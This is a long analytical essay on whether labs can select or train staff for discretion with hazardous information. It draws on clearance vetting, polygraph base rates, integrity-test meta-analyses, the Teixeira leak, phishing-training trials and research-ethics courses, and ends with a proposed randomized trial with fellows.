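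Guideline K is based on how someone has handled protected information in the past, so it can't be used to assess a new graduate who has never held any. It also doesn't cover withholding information that a colleague needed.

Guideline K, which covers the handling of protected information, seldom decides contested clearance cases. An updated version of ClearanceJobs' *Handling Classified National Security Information* (2011) counts about 462 initial decisions that the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals posted in 2021, of which three involved Guideline K. Such cases often also raise concerns about personal conduct or misuse of computers. These are only the disputes that reached a hearing, so the count doesn't mean that mishandling is rare, but it does suggest that officials deny clearances mostly for other reasons.

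### From periodic to continuous checks

Officials used to recheck people with a secret clearance every ten years and people with a top secret clearance every five, according to Vergun's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. Someone could be arrested or fall deep into debt soon after one check and not be checked again for years. Continuous vetting instead searches records automatically and alerts officials when something new appears. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most clearance investigations, stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the government's *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026).

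Executive Gov reports that about 948,000 contractor employees are enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board for people with clearances, reports about 1.13 new alerts worth acting on per 100 people every three months. If that rate holds for everyone enrolled, officials have about 43,000 alerts to deal with in each three-month period.

The system should detect debts and arrests sooner. It will be much less useful for detecting poor discretion, because a scientist who tells a rival too much over dinner leaves no record.

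### What is known about mistakes

An adjudicator can clear someone who later leaks, or refuse someone who would never have leaked. Nobody can observe the wrongful refusals directly, because the people refused never receive the information they would have protected. There seems to be no public estimate of how often either mistake happens.

GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that more than 60% of the clearance data it reviewed was unreliable, even though the data covered simpler matters such as how long investigations took. The government's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* (2026) counts the alerts that gave officials information that neither the person nor anyone else had already reported. This is a good measure of what automatic checks add, but it doesn't show how often the final decisions are right. Contractors have also complained about the lack of information. Jamison (2026),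 in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that DCSA is now gathering more data on how it handles and resolves alerts.

In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that dozens of immigration employees had stayed in sensitive posts despite security concerns. The department said it was "simply incorrect" to suggest that they had gone years without proper vetting (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). Whoever is right, a few dozen cases at one department are too few to estimate the error rate of a system that covers millions of people.

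### The polygraph and the base-rate problem

Some agencies also use the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, sponsored a National Research Council review of the evidence. The review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), contains a calculation that applies to any test for rare misconduct.

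*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) describes a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The agency screens them with a test that has an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is more accurate than the evidence suggests polygraphs are. If the agency sets the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, the other two pass and 1,598 innocent people fail. Only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy.

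The agency can set a stricter standard for failing someone, so that only 39 innocent people fail, but then the test catches two spies and misses eight. It classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, which is less than the 99.9% the agency would get right by trusting everybody without a test.

The cause is the base rate, or how common something is in a group before anyone takes a test. In the first version, the test fails 80% of spies and only 16% of innocent people. But there are 999 innocent people for each spy, and 16% of a huge group is far more than 80% of a tiny one. The same test does much better where guilt is more common:

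| Spies among 10,000 people | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 400 | 1,520 | 21% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 83% |

The last row is closer to a criminal investigation with two suspects, one of whom is guilty. Even if a detective and a personnel office used the same machine equally well, the detective would have much better reason to believe the result.

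Screening questions are also harder to answer than questions about a specific incident. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but an honest employee asked whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may not know what counts. All 57 studies that the council used to estimate accuracy involved specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and it found only one flawed field study that bore directly on screening job applicants. Anxiety about the test can look like lying, and a trained spy may be able to disguise the signs. A lab that gave applicants a polygraph test and asked whether they had ever been indiscreet would have all these problems, and its question would be vaguer than the government's.

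The polygraph may still be useful, because employees who believe in it may confess or may never break the rules. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the review, told reporters that "The tests may deter, but they will not do a good job of detecting" (Fienberg 2002, statement at the release of *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*). He added that this benefit may not last, because it depends on people thinking the machine is accurate.

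The council advised agencies that kept the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors similarly use a cheap screening test to decide who needs a more accurate one, but no such follow-up test exists for spies. The clearance guidelines now forbid officials to act against anyone solely because of a polygraph reading. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expanding and abolishing the department's polygraph screening among the options for Congress.

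### Integrity tests

Private employers use questionnaires called integrity tests. Overt tests include direct questions about applicants' views on dishonesty, and some include questions about what applicants have stolen. Personality-based tests measure traits such as dependability without making their purpose obvious. Researchers judge these tests by their predictive validity, which is how well scores forecast later behaviour. They usually report it as a correlation from 0 (no use) to 1 (a perfect forecast).

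The best-known favourable review of integrity tests is *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993). It pooled 665 correlations covering more than 576,000 data points and estimated a validity of 0.41 for predicting supervisors' ratings of job performance. The technical report behind it, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992), gives 0.47 for counterproductive behaviour, which includes theft, absence and breaking rules.

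Validity is likely to be lower than 0.47 in practice, because many of the studies tested people who already had jobs, or had people take the test and report their own misconduct on the same day. Someone willing to admit to theft on one form will probably admit to it on another. Ones and colleagues therefore looked separately at studies that tested applicants and later measured misconduct using evidence other than the applicants' own admissions. In those studies, validity was 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for personality-based ones. For theft alone, the validity of overt tests was 0.13. That figure may be low partly because employers rarely catch thieves, but Ones and colleagues calculated that correcting for even very unreliable theft records would raise it only to about 0.20.

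The theft figure is the one that should worry a lab, because leaking secrets, like theft, is a narrow kind of misconduct that employers often fail to detect, whereas absences are easy to count.

Almost 20 years later, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, pooled 104 studies that met stricter standards. They got 0.15 for job performance and 0.32 for counterproductive behaviour. The second of these figures depends heavily on who reported the behaviour:

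| Source of the evidence about misconduct | Correlation with test scores |
|---|---|
| Employees' own reports | 0.42 |
| Employers' records | 0.15 |
| Other people's reports | 0.11 |

The lower results seem to be partly due to the choice of studies. In *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, a reply to critics, Van Iddekinge and colleagues said that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Some kinds of study they excluded looked inflated, such as comparisons of test scores with polygraph results, where validity reached 0.80. They also found that studies by test publishers reported a validity of 0.27 for job performance, against 0.12 in other studies. Their main figures did not adjust for hired staff varying less in their scores than applicants do, but a trial adjustment raised the figure for job performance only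 from 0.15 to 0.18.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), who had written the original review, objected in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* that the new review covered only part of the evidence. Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, then compared both reviews using only studies that had tested applicants and avoided self-reports. They thought that neither the excluded studies nor the statistical adjustments were likely to explain the gap. Neither review team had published every figure it used, so Sackett and Schmitt could not find the cause. Employers therefore have a range of estimates, and the lower end is safer for anything that shows up only in company records.

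Test publishers still take part in this research. In *Los predictores de personalidad normales y perjudiciales de los comportamientos laborales contraproductivos*, Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues (2026) related personality scales to 11 kinds of misconduct. They found that three scales for troublesome traits, including "Mischievous", were consistently the strongest predictors of the overt kinds. Three of the four authors work for Hogan, which sells the tests.

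### What a test like this would do for a lab

Suppose a lab is about to hire 1,000 people, 50 of whom (5%) would go on to commit a serious breach. Everyone has some underlying tendency to commit a breach, and these 50 have the strongest. Assume this tendency and the test scores are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.3 between them. The lab rejects the worst-scoring fifth, or 200 people.

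The screen rejects about 200 people, including about 20 of the 50 (41%) who would have done something wrong. Rejecting the same number at random would have removed ten of the 50. The other 180 people the screen rejects, or nine in ten, would have done nothing wrong.

| Correlation | Future breachers rejected, out of 50 | Harmless people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 190 |
| 0.15 | 15 | 185 |
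| 0.30 | 20 | 180 |
| 0.39 | 24 | 176 |

Among the 800 people the employer hires, the share who will commit a serious breach falls from 5% to 3.7%. In a team of 20 who all know the same secret, the chance of having at least one such person falls from 64% to 53%. That is a real gain, and it might satisfy a supermarket choosing among hundreds of similar applicants. A lab that needs one of the few people who understand both virology and machine learning would lose far more by screening this way, since any of the 180 might have been that person.

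The numbers also depend on which breach the lab is trying to prevent. If only 1% of applicants would commit it, the same cut-off would reject about five of them and 195 harmless people. If 30% would, because the lab counts every indiscreet remark, about 90 of the 200 people it rejects would be ones it wanted to avoid. It would still hire another 210 such people, so careful hiring can't do much about a fault as common as repeating a friend's secret.

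None of these correlations comes from a test of discretion. The correlation could be lower than 0.3 if a questionnaire about stealing stationery were used to predict which scientists will misjudge what a rival could do with a result.

### A cleared man whose colleagues noticed

Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He received a top secret clearance in June 2021. The FBI believes that by February 2022 he had begun posting classified information on Discord, a chat platform. Agents arrested him in April 2023, and he later pleaded guilty.

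The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four occasions on which colleagues noticed Jack Teixeira's suspicious behavior. In the summer of 2022, someone saw him reading intelligence that he did not need for his work. In September, a colleague saw him copying some of it onto a sticky note. His superiors told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he shredded it. In October, he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that those present wondered how he knew so much, and he was ordered to stop. In January 2023, a colleague caught him reading intelligence again.

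Three people in Jack Teixeira's chain of supervision knew they had to report what they had seen but deliberately did not report it fully. Some in the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". After the fourth incident, security officials heard only a much milder version. The inspector general concluded that a proper report from any of the three could have shortened the leak by several months. The Air National Guard later took action against 15 people, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*.

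Investigators doing the original background check found some negative information about Teixeira, but adjudicators weighed it against the rest of his history and cleared him. There were signs that he could have been placed under extra monitoring. His unit knew he had been cleared but never learned of the concerns, because officials do not routinely pass on what a check finds.

The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. The unit encouraged its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings to understand the purpose of their work, and many people there believed that a clearance entitled them to read anything on the system, so Teixeira's curiosity would have stood out less. Even so, his colleagues had far better evidence than any hiring test could have given them. Very few people with clearances leak secrets, but the share must be much higher among those who keep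 copying intelligence after being ordered to stop.

As the reason his colleagues gave illustrates, people are less likely to report a worrying habit if they think the company will end a friend's career over it. Conjecture's promise of leniency for honest mistakes is a better policy in this respect than firing people immediately, provided that someone also follows up the reports.

### Scenario questions with disputed answers

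Most labs cannot run background investigations, but they can ask applicants what to do about a difficult case, which psychologists call a situational judgement test. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) summarise how well common hiring methods predict job performance. Situational judgement tests had a correlation of 0.26 with performance, whether they asked what someone should do or what they would do. The correlation was 0.31 for integrity tests and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. It was highest, at 0.42, for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a set standard.

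These figures describe overall performance, so they support structured interviewing in general, not any particular question about secrets. They also vary considerably between workplaces. Another drawback of scenario tests is that White applicants scored, on average, more than a third of a standard deviation higher than Black applicants, compared with a tenth for integrity tests. *The Validity of Single-Response Situational Judgment Tests* (2025), a review of a newer format, called it promising but noted that most of the studies took place in laboratories where little was at stake.

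Discretion is especially hard to score because experts disagree about the right answers. The American biosecurity board voted 12 to 6 on the bird flu paper. If that decision were an exam question and the majority view were the correct answer, a third of the voters would have got it wrong. On an exam with ten such questions and a pass mark of six, an expert who sides with the majority two times in three has a 21% chance of failing.

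Scoring how applicants reach their answers makes more sense. An interviewer could describe a researcher who discovers that a cheap training method also makes a model harder to monitor, and say that an outside evaluator has asked about the model. Good applicants would want to know what the evaluator has permission to see, who else has the finding, and whether a warning about monitoring would still be useful if it left out the method. The interviewer could then change one fact, so that the evaluator also works for a rival, or a flawed model goes on sale tomorrow. An applicant who gives the same answer every time is applying a habit of secrecy or openness.

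Applicants can tell interviewers what they want to hear. A practical exercise makes this harder, and Sackett and colleagues found that methods that sample the work generally predict job performance better than those that measure broad traits. A lab could give applicants a fictional set of test results and ask for three summaries, one for the board, one for an outside evaluator and one for the public. Assessors would check whether the public summary gave away the method and whether the board's summary left out the danger. The UK AI Security Institute already uses a take-home exercise, so this task would not require a new kind of hiring process.

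### References about past confidences

Former colleagues have seen how an applicant behaves when nobody is scoring it. A general question such as "Is she discreet?" invites a polite yes. It is better to ask about a time when the applicant knew something that others wanted to know, what the applicant did, and whether the applicant ever passed on a warning that was difficult to give. The lab should ask for the behaviour and not the secret. (A referee who tells a stranger the whole story has at least supplied some evidence about the referee.)

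A clean reference deserves some weight but not much. Suppose a fifth of applicants are careless, each careless applicant has let slip three confidences, and a referee has a one in five chance of knowing about any one of them. About half of the careless applicants would get a clean reference from an honest referee. Someone with such a reference would have an 11% chance of being careless, down from 20%. But applicants choose their referees, and may well choose people who know of nothing bad.

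References also favour people who have already held secrets. A referee from a company that resented being criticised may describe a justified warning as a breach of trust. The lab should therefore ask what happened before accepting that description. The survey by Sackett and colleagues gives no figure for references, so the case for using them here is based on common sense.

### Widening access in steps

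An employer can also put off part of the judgement until after hiring. A new researcher begins with information that would do little harm if it leaked, and receives more sensitive material as colleagues see how they handle it. Similarly, adjudicators in the clearance system who have doubts about someone can approve them on conditions, such as extra monitoring or limits on what they may see.

In the earlier example, 50 people in 1,000 would commit a serious breach. If each has a 10% chance a month of visibly mishandling low-risk information, and managers notice half of these lapses, the lab will have spotted 26% of them after six months. If managers notice every lapse, it will have spotted 47%, which is about as good as the test that removed 41%, without turning away 180 harmless people at the start. Some harmless people would also slip up, but a manager could correct them and see whether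 they improved, as Guideline K recommends.

The percentages are invented, and the method has gaps. A patient spy will behave well until they get access to valuable files. Someone else may be careful with dull information but still need to talk about a frightening result. Waiting also slows safety work, because a new tester who cannot see alarming findings for six months cannot help with them. A lab could shorten the wait for people whose work is urgent and monitor them more closely.

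Someone also has to decide at each step whether to widen the new researcher's access. If access widens automatically after six months, the lab has only delayed the risk. The decision requires asking the researcher's colleagues what they have noticed, including whether the researcher spoke up when something needed sharing. Teixeira's superiors saw four warnings and never reduced his access.

### Finding out whether any of it works

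A lab could test these methods on its own staff by scoring applicants on a scenario exercise, withholding the scores from managers, and comparing the scores some years later with how the people hired had behaved. The comparison should include reported accidents and failures to pass on warnings as well as dismissals, because dismissals partly reflect how well someone got along with management.

One lab would probably see too few serious breaches to learn much. If 5% of 200 new staff committed one, that would be ten people. Four of the ten would typically score in the worst fifth on a test with a correlation of 0.3, compared with two on a useless test. But even on a useless test, four or more would score there 12% of the time by chance. Several labs and government institutes would have to agree on the same exercise and pool their results, which they could do without telling each other what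 anyone had leaked.

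## Training studies: can discretion be taught?

Any selection test accurate enough to catch some indiscreet applicants would also reject many harmless ones, so it would help if ordinary recruits could learn discretion on the job. Some parts are probably easier to teach than others. Staff have to know the rules, such as who is on a project's access list. They also have to notice when a situation calls for care, as the hospital staff who discussed patients in lifts failed to do. They have to judge how much harm a piece of information could do and who needs it despite the risk, and hold back when a friend or senior colleague presses them for an answer.

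Teaching one of these parts may not improve another. When Szilard asked Fermi in 1939 to keep fission research secret, Fermi understood the request but disagreed about the danger. A reminder to be careful would not have changed his mind, though it might have helped the hospital staff.

### A trial with 19,789 hospital staff

The largest body of evidence comes from computer security, where employers try to teach staff to spot phishing emails, which pose as ordinary messages to get the reader to click on a harmful link or give away a password. Many employers send their own staff harmless imitations and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), tested this method over eight months at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system with 19,789 eligible staff.

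The hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups and sent each person one fake email a month. People in the control group who clicked saw an error page and did not learn that the email was a test. In the other four groups, people who clicked saw either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, which was either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%. Averaged across the emails, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more, with fewer than 2% of recipients clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 31% on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of staff had clicked at least once.

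The lesson had little chance to work because few people took it. Only people who clicked could see it, typically about a tenth of the staff in any month. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. The 1.7-point difference is therefore an average that includes many people in the "trained" groups who had never seen a lesson. If, as an illustration, a third of the people in those groups had seen one by a typical month, the difference among that third would be about five points. This suggests that the method of delivery was a large part of the problem.

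People who completed an interactive lesson later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who received one but didn't complete it. For the pages of tips, each additional lesson completed was associated with about 18% higher odds of clicking. Neither comparison was randomized. People who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with, and only people who keep clicking can finish several.

Staff also had to take a general security course every year, much of it about phishing. Those who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. If the course had worked and then worn off, the recent group should have clicked less, so the course probably never had much effect on clicking.

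### Noticing a fake email and judging a real secret

The trial measures whether people notice a fake email, since a nurse who realises that an email is fake has no reason to click on it. The results suggest that noticing depends heavily on the situation and that a short lesson makes only a slight difference. A lab's staff may likewise be alert when a stranger asks about training methods but fail to notice the risk when the same question comes up over lunch.

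The hospital's exercise provides almost no evidence about judgment, because no part of it resembled the decision a researcher faces after noticing that a result might be hazardous. The researcher still has to decide who could misuse the result, who could defend against it and what to leave out.

The hospital also counted only clicks on fake emails. Someone who ignored every link would have passed all the tests, even if they had missed important genuine emails. The results don't show whether staff got better at telling fake emails from real ones or just became more wary. An employer who counts only leaks can't tell better judgment from greater wariness either.

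### Reminders and lessons

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports more discouraging results from an earlier trial, which followed about 14,000 employees of a company over 15 months. Among those shown a training page with an optional exercise after clicking on a phishing email, 801 clicked on two or more in total, compared with 647 in the group without training. The trial did not test compulsory training.

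*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain 2024) followed this up by separating the effect of the lesson from that of the reminder that comes with it. Training helped a little this time, but the benefit came from periodically reminding people of the threat. Few employees read the content, because they lacked time or did not expect it to be useful. Ho and colleagues report that people trained in that study did no better than people who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. A lab could send a short reminder before a conference or a visit from a rival's staff, which would cost far less than a course.

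*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports the most favourable recent result, based on more than 1,300 employees and over 13,000 fake emails. Susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months of regular tests with immediate feedback. A fall over time is hard to interpret without an untrained group that received the same emails, because switching from a tempting email to a clumsy one can produce a much larger fall. The researchers randomised groups and adjusted for the month, but acknowledge that this did not remove every such influence.

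They also report that about 70% of the people who fell for one email did not do so again. This does not show that training worked, because 54% of the hospital staff who clicked once never clicked again in a trial where training made little difference. Whatever they are taught, most people who make an occasional mistake will not repeat it within a few months.

Their more useful finding for a lab is that new employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce during onboarding periods but accounted for about a quarter of the successful phishing attempts. A newcomer was therefore roughly three times as likely to be fooled as anyone else. New staff do not yet know what a normal request looks like, so the first weeks are a sensible time to teach them whom to ask.

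### Knowledge improves more than behaviour

Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) pooled 69 studies of security training. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour by an estimated 1.02 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 85% of untrained people. The effect on behaviour itself was smaller, at an estimated 0.36 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 64%.

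The range of uncertainty for behaviour is −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be nothing or substantial. Prümmer and colleagues' claim of a "clear inability" to change behaviour is stronger than those figures justify. In remarks quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, Prümmer says that trainers have become very good at changing the precursors to behaviour without changing the behaviour. The gap between the two estimates supports a milder version of this claim. An employer who quizzes staff after a course will usually see a large improvement, but most of it may never affect what staff do.

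Even the knowledge people gain from training fades. In studies cited by Ho and colleagues, quiz scores rose immediately after training, but four or five months later they were no better than before it. In one study, the gain from a single session was gone after a month. People may remember rules about secrets longer if they use them every week, but someone who encounters a hazardous result once in two years will probably have forgotten the course.

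Research on social engineering, in which someone manipulates people into giving away information or access, comes closer to studying whether people can hold back under pressure. *How effective are social engineering interventions?* pools 37 results from 19 experiments with 23,146 people and finds that some kinds of training work much better than others, so a good result for one course is weak evidence for a different one. These experiments also concern deception, while a lab employee may get questions from a friend who works elsewhere and is sincerely curious. Someone who has learned to be suspicious of strangers may not know how to refuse a friend politely.

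### Courses in research ethics

Universities have spent decades teaching scientists to handle data honestly, credit colleagues and protect the people they study. These courses deal with judgement more directly than phishing lessons do. But *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* cites Michael Kalichman, a specialist in the subject, as saying "we don't know" whether they work. The results are hard to compare because courses vary widely in their aims and evaluators measure very different things.

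The taxonomy points to two attempts to pool the evidence, by Antes and colleagues (2009) and Watts and colleagues (2017). Antes and colleagues combined 26 evaluations and found a modest benefit overall. Watts and colleagues found that it depended on what the evaluators had tested:

| Outcome | Average effect, in standard deviations | Share of untrained people whom the average trained person would surpass |
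|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.78 | 78% |
| Moral reasoning | 0.39 | 65% |
| Moral judgement | 0.25 | 60% |

Knowledge again improves most, which can make a poor course look good. In the 2017 figures, courses of under eight hours had an average effect of 0.61, compared with 0.39 for courses of 16 hours or more. The short courses may have done better only because their evaluators more often tested what students remembered, which is easier to improve than how they reason.

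In the 2009 analysis, the courses that worked best were separate seminars, not parts of other courses. They used cases, involved the students actively and had them practise realistic decisions. In a more recent analysis of 30 evaluations of research integrity training, students learned most when they had to imagine how they would personally deal with a problem, including the emotions and pressures involved. Detached discussion of other people's dilemmas was less effective, although many teachers consider it the best method.

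The same analysis found that teaching official guidelines improved students' knowledge but not their judgement. On the whole, courses that did not have students apply guidelines did better, possibly because students put less effort into working out an answer they have just been given. A lab could therefore teach its access rules separately, and let staff struggle with a hard case before showing them how the company would handle it.

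*Academic integrity across educational levels*, a study of students in four European countries, likewise found that practical training close to students' daily work was generally more effective than dedicated integrity courses. It also recommends teaching the values behind the rules, so that students can handle cases the rules do not settle. Rules often do not settle how to handle hazardous findings either.

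### From better answers to better conduct

Ordinary courses may do less than the pooled figures suggest. *Evaluating the effects that existing instruction*, a paper on how universities teach research ethics, describes a study of courses already running at American research universities and medical schools. The researchers contacted more than 200 instructors, and 40 enrolled their courses. A test of ethical decisions, completed by 173 participants, showed that the courses did not make their decisions more ethical. This result is more disappointing because instructors who volunteer for an evaluation are probably more confident in their teaching than those who decline.

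Few researchers have checked how students behave after ethics training. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. Together they suggested that ethics classes had no overall effect, but he thought the evidence was too limited to conclude much. Reviews of research-integrity courses include a category called "behaviour", but it covers what people plan to do as well as what they do.

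By a rough calculation, a course's effect on behaviour could be about a third of its effect on moral judgement. Measures of moral judgement explain about 10% to 15% of the variation in moral behaviour, a correlation of about 0.35. In the analysis of 30 evaluations, courses improved judgement by an estimated 0.33 standard deviations, after an adjustment for studies that seemed to be missing. If the correlation is entirely causal, such a course would improve behaviour by about 0.12 standard deviations. The average trained person would then behave better than 55% of untrained people, compared with 50% without training.

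Courses can also make people readier to act without improving their judgement. In one evaluation, two forms of research-ethics teaching raised students' moral courage and their confidence that they could act on their principles, but neither improved their judgement or their knowledge of the rules. Greater confidence would help a tester who knows about a danger and is afraid to report it, but it would do harm in someone who overestimates the value of publishing a hazardous result, because doubt may be all that keeps that person from publishing.

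### Biologists and medical students

Governments have hoped that education would make biologists more careful about misuse. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* reports that members of the Biological Weapons Convention singled out education in 2011, when they agreed to review scientific developments every year. Studies in countries including Britain, the United States, Kenya and Ukraine had found that working biologists knew little about how others could misuse their research.

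Many scientists still receive no teaching on the subject. Only 13% of the American biologists whom Greene and colleagues asked had attended training focused on deliberate misuse. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, an account of a Swiss initiative, reports that graduate students had never discussed misuse at university, even in courses on scientific integrity and laboratory safety. The scientists most aware of the risk of misuse worked with dangerous agents such as influenza virus and talked about it regularly in their laboratories. They may have learned from those conversations, or their work may have given them more reason to think about the danger.

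All this shows that teaching is lacking, but not that it works. To test that, evaluators would need to compare what biologists did after taking a course with what similar biologists did without one. They could check, for example, whether the biologists had sought advice before an experiment or changed how they shared a result. They would also need to judge whether those changes were sensible, because if they counted only precautions, a course that frightened biologists into dropping useful experiments would look like a success.

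Doctors have a much older duty of confidentiality, which medical schools teach as part of ethics. *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* (Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 26 studies of ethics teaching for medical students and doctors. The studies either tested people before and after a course or compared them with people who had not taken it. The first design is weaker, because medical students also learn on the wards and may improve without a course. A general ethics score can also rise without any change in how someone treats patients' secrets.

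Hospitals could measure that directly by repeating the lift study by Ubel and colleagues before and after a course, and at a second hospital without one. If observers again heard about one breach in every 14 trips, a hospital would need about 640 trips in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. It would need more if observers kept overhearing the same few talkative people. The study would measure what staff do when they have forgotten that anyone is listening, and it would be cheap, though tedious.

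### What fellowships could practise

Many newcomers enter AI safety and biosecurity through reading groups and fellowships, where they study the field or do a research project with a mentor. Mentors may share unpublished results with them, so this is a natural time to learn discretion. A fellowship could assign Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance on biosecurity conversations and Nonlinear's summary of writing on information hazards.

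Judging by research-ethics courses, fellows who only read such texts will probably learn the terms and rules but improve little at applying them. The guidance contains material they could practice on. For example, it distinguishes between mentioning that some DNA suppliers screen orders badly and naming those suppliers. A teacher could give fellows both versions without the verdict, ask what they would say about each and to whom, and then ask what changed between the two. Fellows could also take turns practicing how to refuse to answer a friend's question, since someone can know they should refuse without knowing how to say it.

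Fellows will probably pay more attention than the hospital employees did, because they chose the subject and because leaving a small group after ten seconds is harder than closing a web page. Phishing lessons also worked better in laboratory experiments, where volunteers spent several minutes on them. But a course that works for keen volunteers may fail when a large AI lab requires everyone to take it.

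### A trial with fellows

Several fellowships could test such training together by randomly assigning fellows to one of three groups. All three groups would receive written guidance. The second would also get a one-line monthly reminder, and the third would get the reminders and a three-hour workshop built around practice. Lain's results make it doubtful that the workshop would add anything to the reminders, and comparing the second and third groups would test this.

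Before the training, soon after it and six months later, fellows would write down what they would do in a set of scenarios. A panel with members from AI safety, biosecurity and computer security, and at least one person from outside these fields, would score the answers without knowing who had received which training. The panel would give each answer one score for needless sharing and another for needless silence. If panel members disagreed about what to disclose, they would score only whether the fellow had spotted the important considerations and known whom to consult.

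Written answers show what people think they should do, so the organisers would also plant harmless confidences to see how fellows behave. A staff member might privately tell a fellow who the surprise speaker at the closing dinner will be, and a week later someone working with the researchers would casually ask the fellow who it is. Other tests would require the fellow to speak. For example, just before another team is due to use a dataset, a fellow might receive a confidential message revealing that the dataset contains an error. A discreet fellow would warn the team that the data are faulty without forwarding the message.

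The organisers would have to tell fellows at the start that the programme includes unannounced exercises, obtain their consent, and explain each exercise afterwards. They should also promise not to use the results in references or hiring, much as UC San Diego Health assured its staff that the phishing tests would not affect their jobs. Fellows who expect a test will be more careful than usual, but this applies to all three groups. A greater difficulty is that fellows in the same programme talk to each other. (Anyone who warns the others about a planted secret has at least failed one of the tests.)

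Some invented results show why silence needs to be scored as well as leaks. Suppose fellows without the workshop reveal 26% of the planted secrets, the rate at which Salerno and Slepian's participants had revealed secrets confided in them, and fail to pass on 20% of the warnings. Fellows who took the workshop reveal only 10% of the secrets but fail to pass on 40% of the warnings. If there are equal numbers of secrets and warnings, the workshop has raised the overall error rate from 23% to 25% by teaching people to keep quiet, yet a study that scored only leaks would record an improvement.

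The main practical obstacle is sample size. If each fellow received one planted secret, the organisers would need about 145 fellows per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the leak rate from 26% to 13%, and the same chance of detecting an improvement of 0.33 standard deviations in the scenario scores. If a fifth of the fellows missed the follow-up, the organisers would have to recruit about 540 in all, which would take a programme with 50 places a year nearly 11 years. They would need more than 1,100 fellows per group to detect a fall in the leak rate from 26% to 21%.

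Planting several secrets with each fellow would reduce these numbers somewhat. It would also show whether a few fellows caused most of the leaks, and whether the workshop changed those fellows.

The follow-up should use new secrets and take place at least six months after the workshop, when quiz gains from security training have usually disappeared. Even then, the trial would test discretion only where mistakes do little harm. The scenarios can cover dangerous results, but they measure only what people say they would do.
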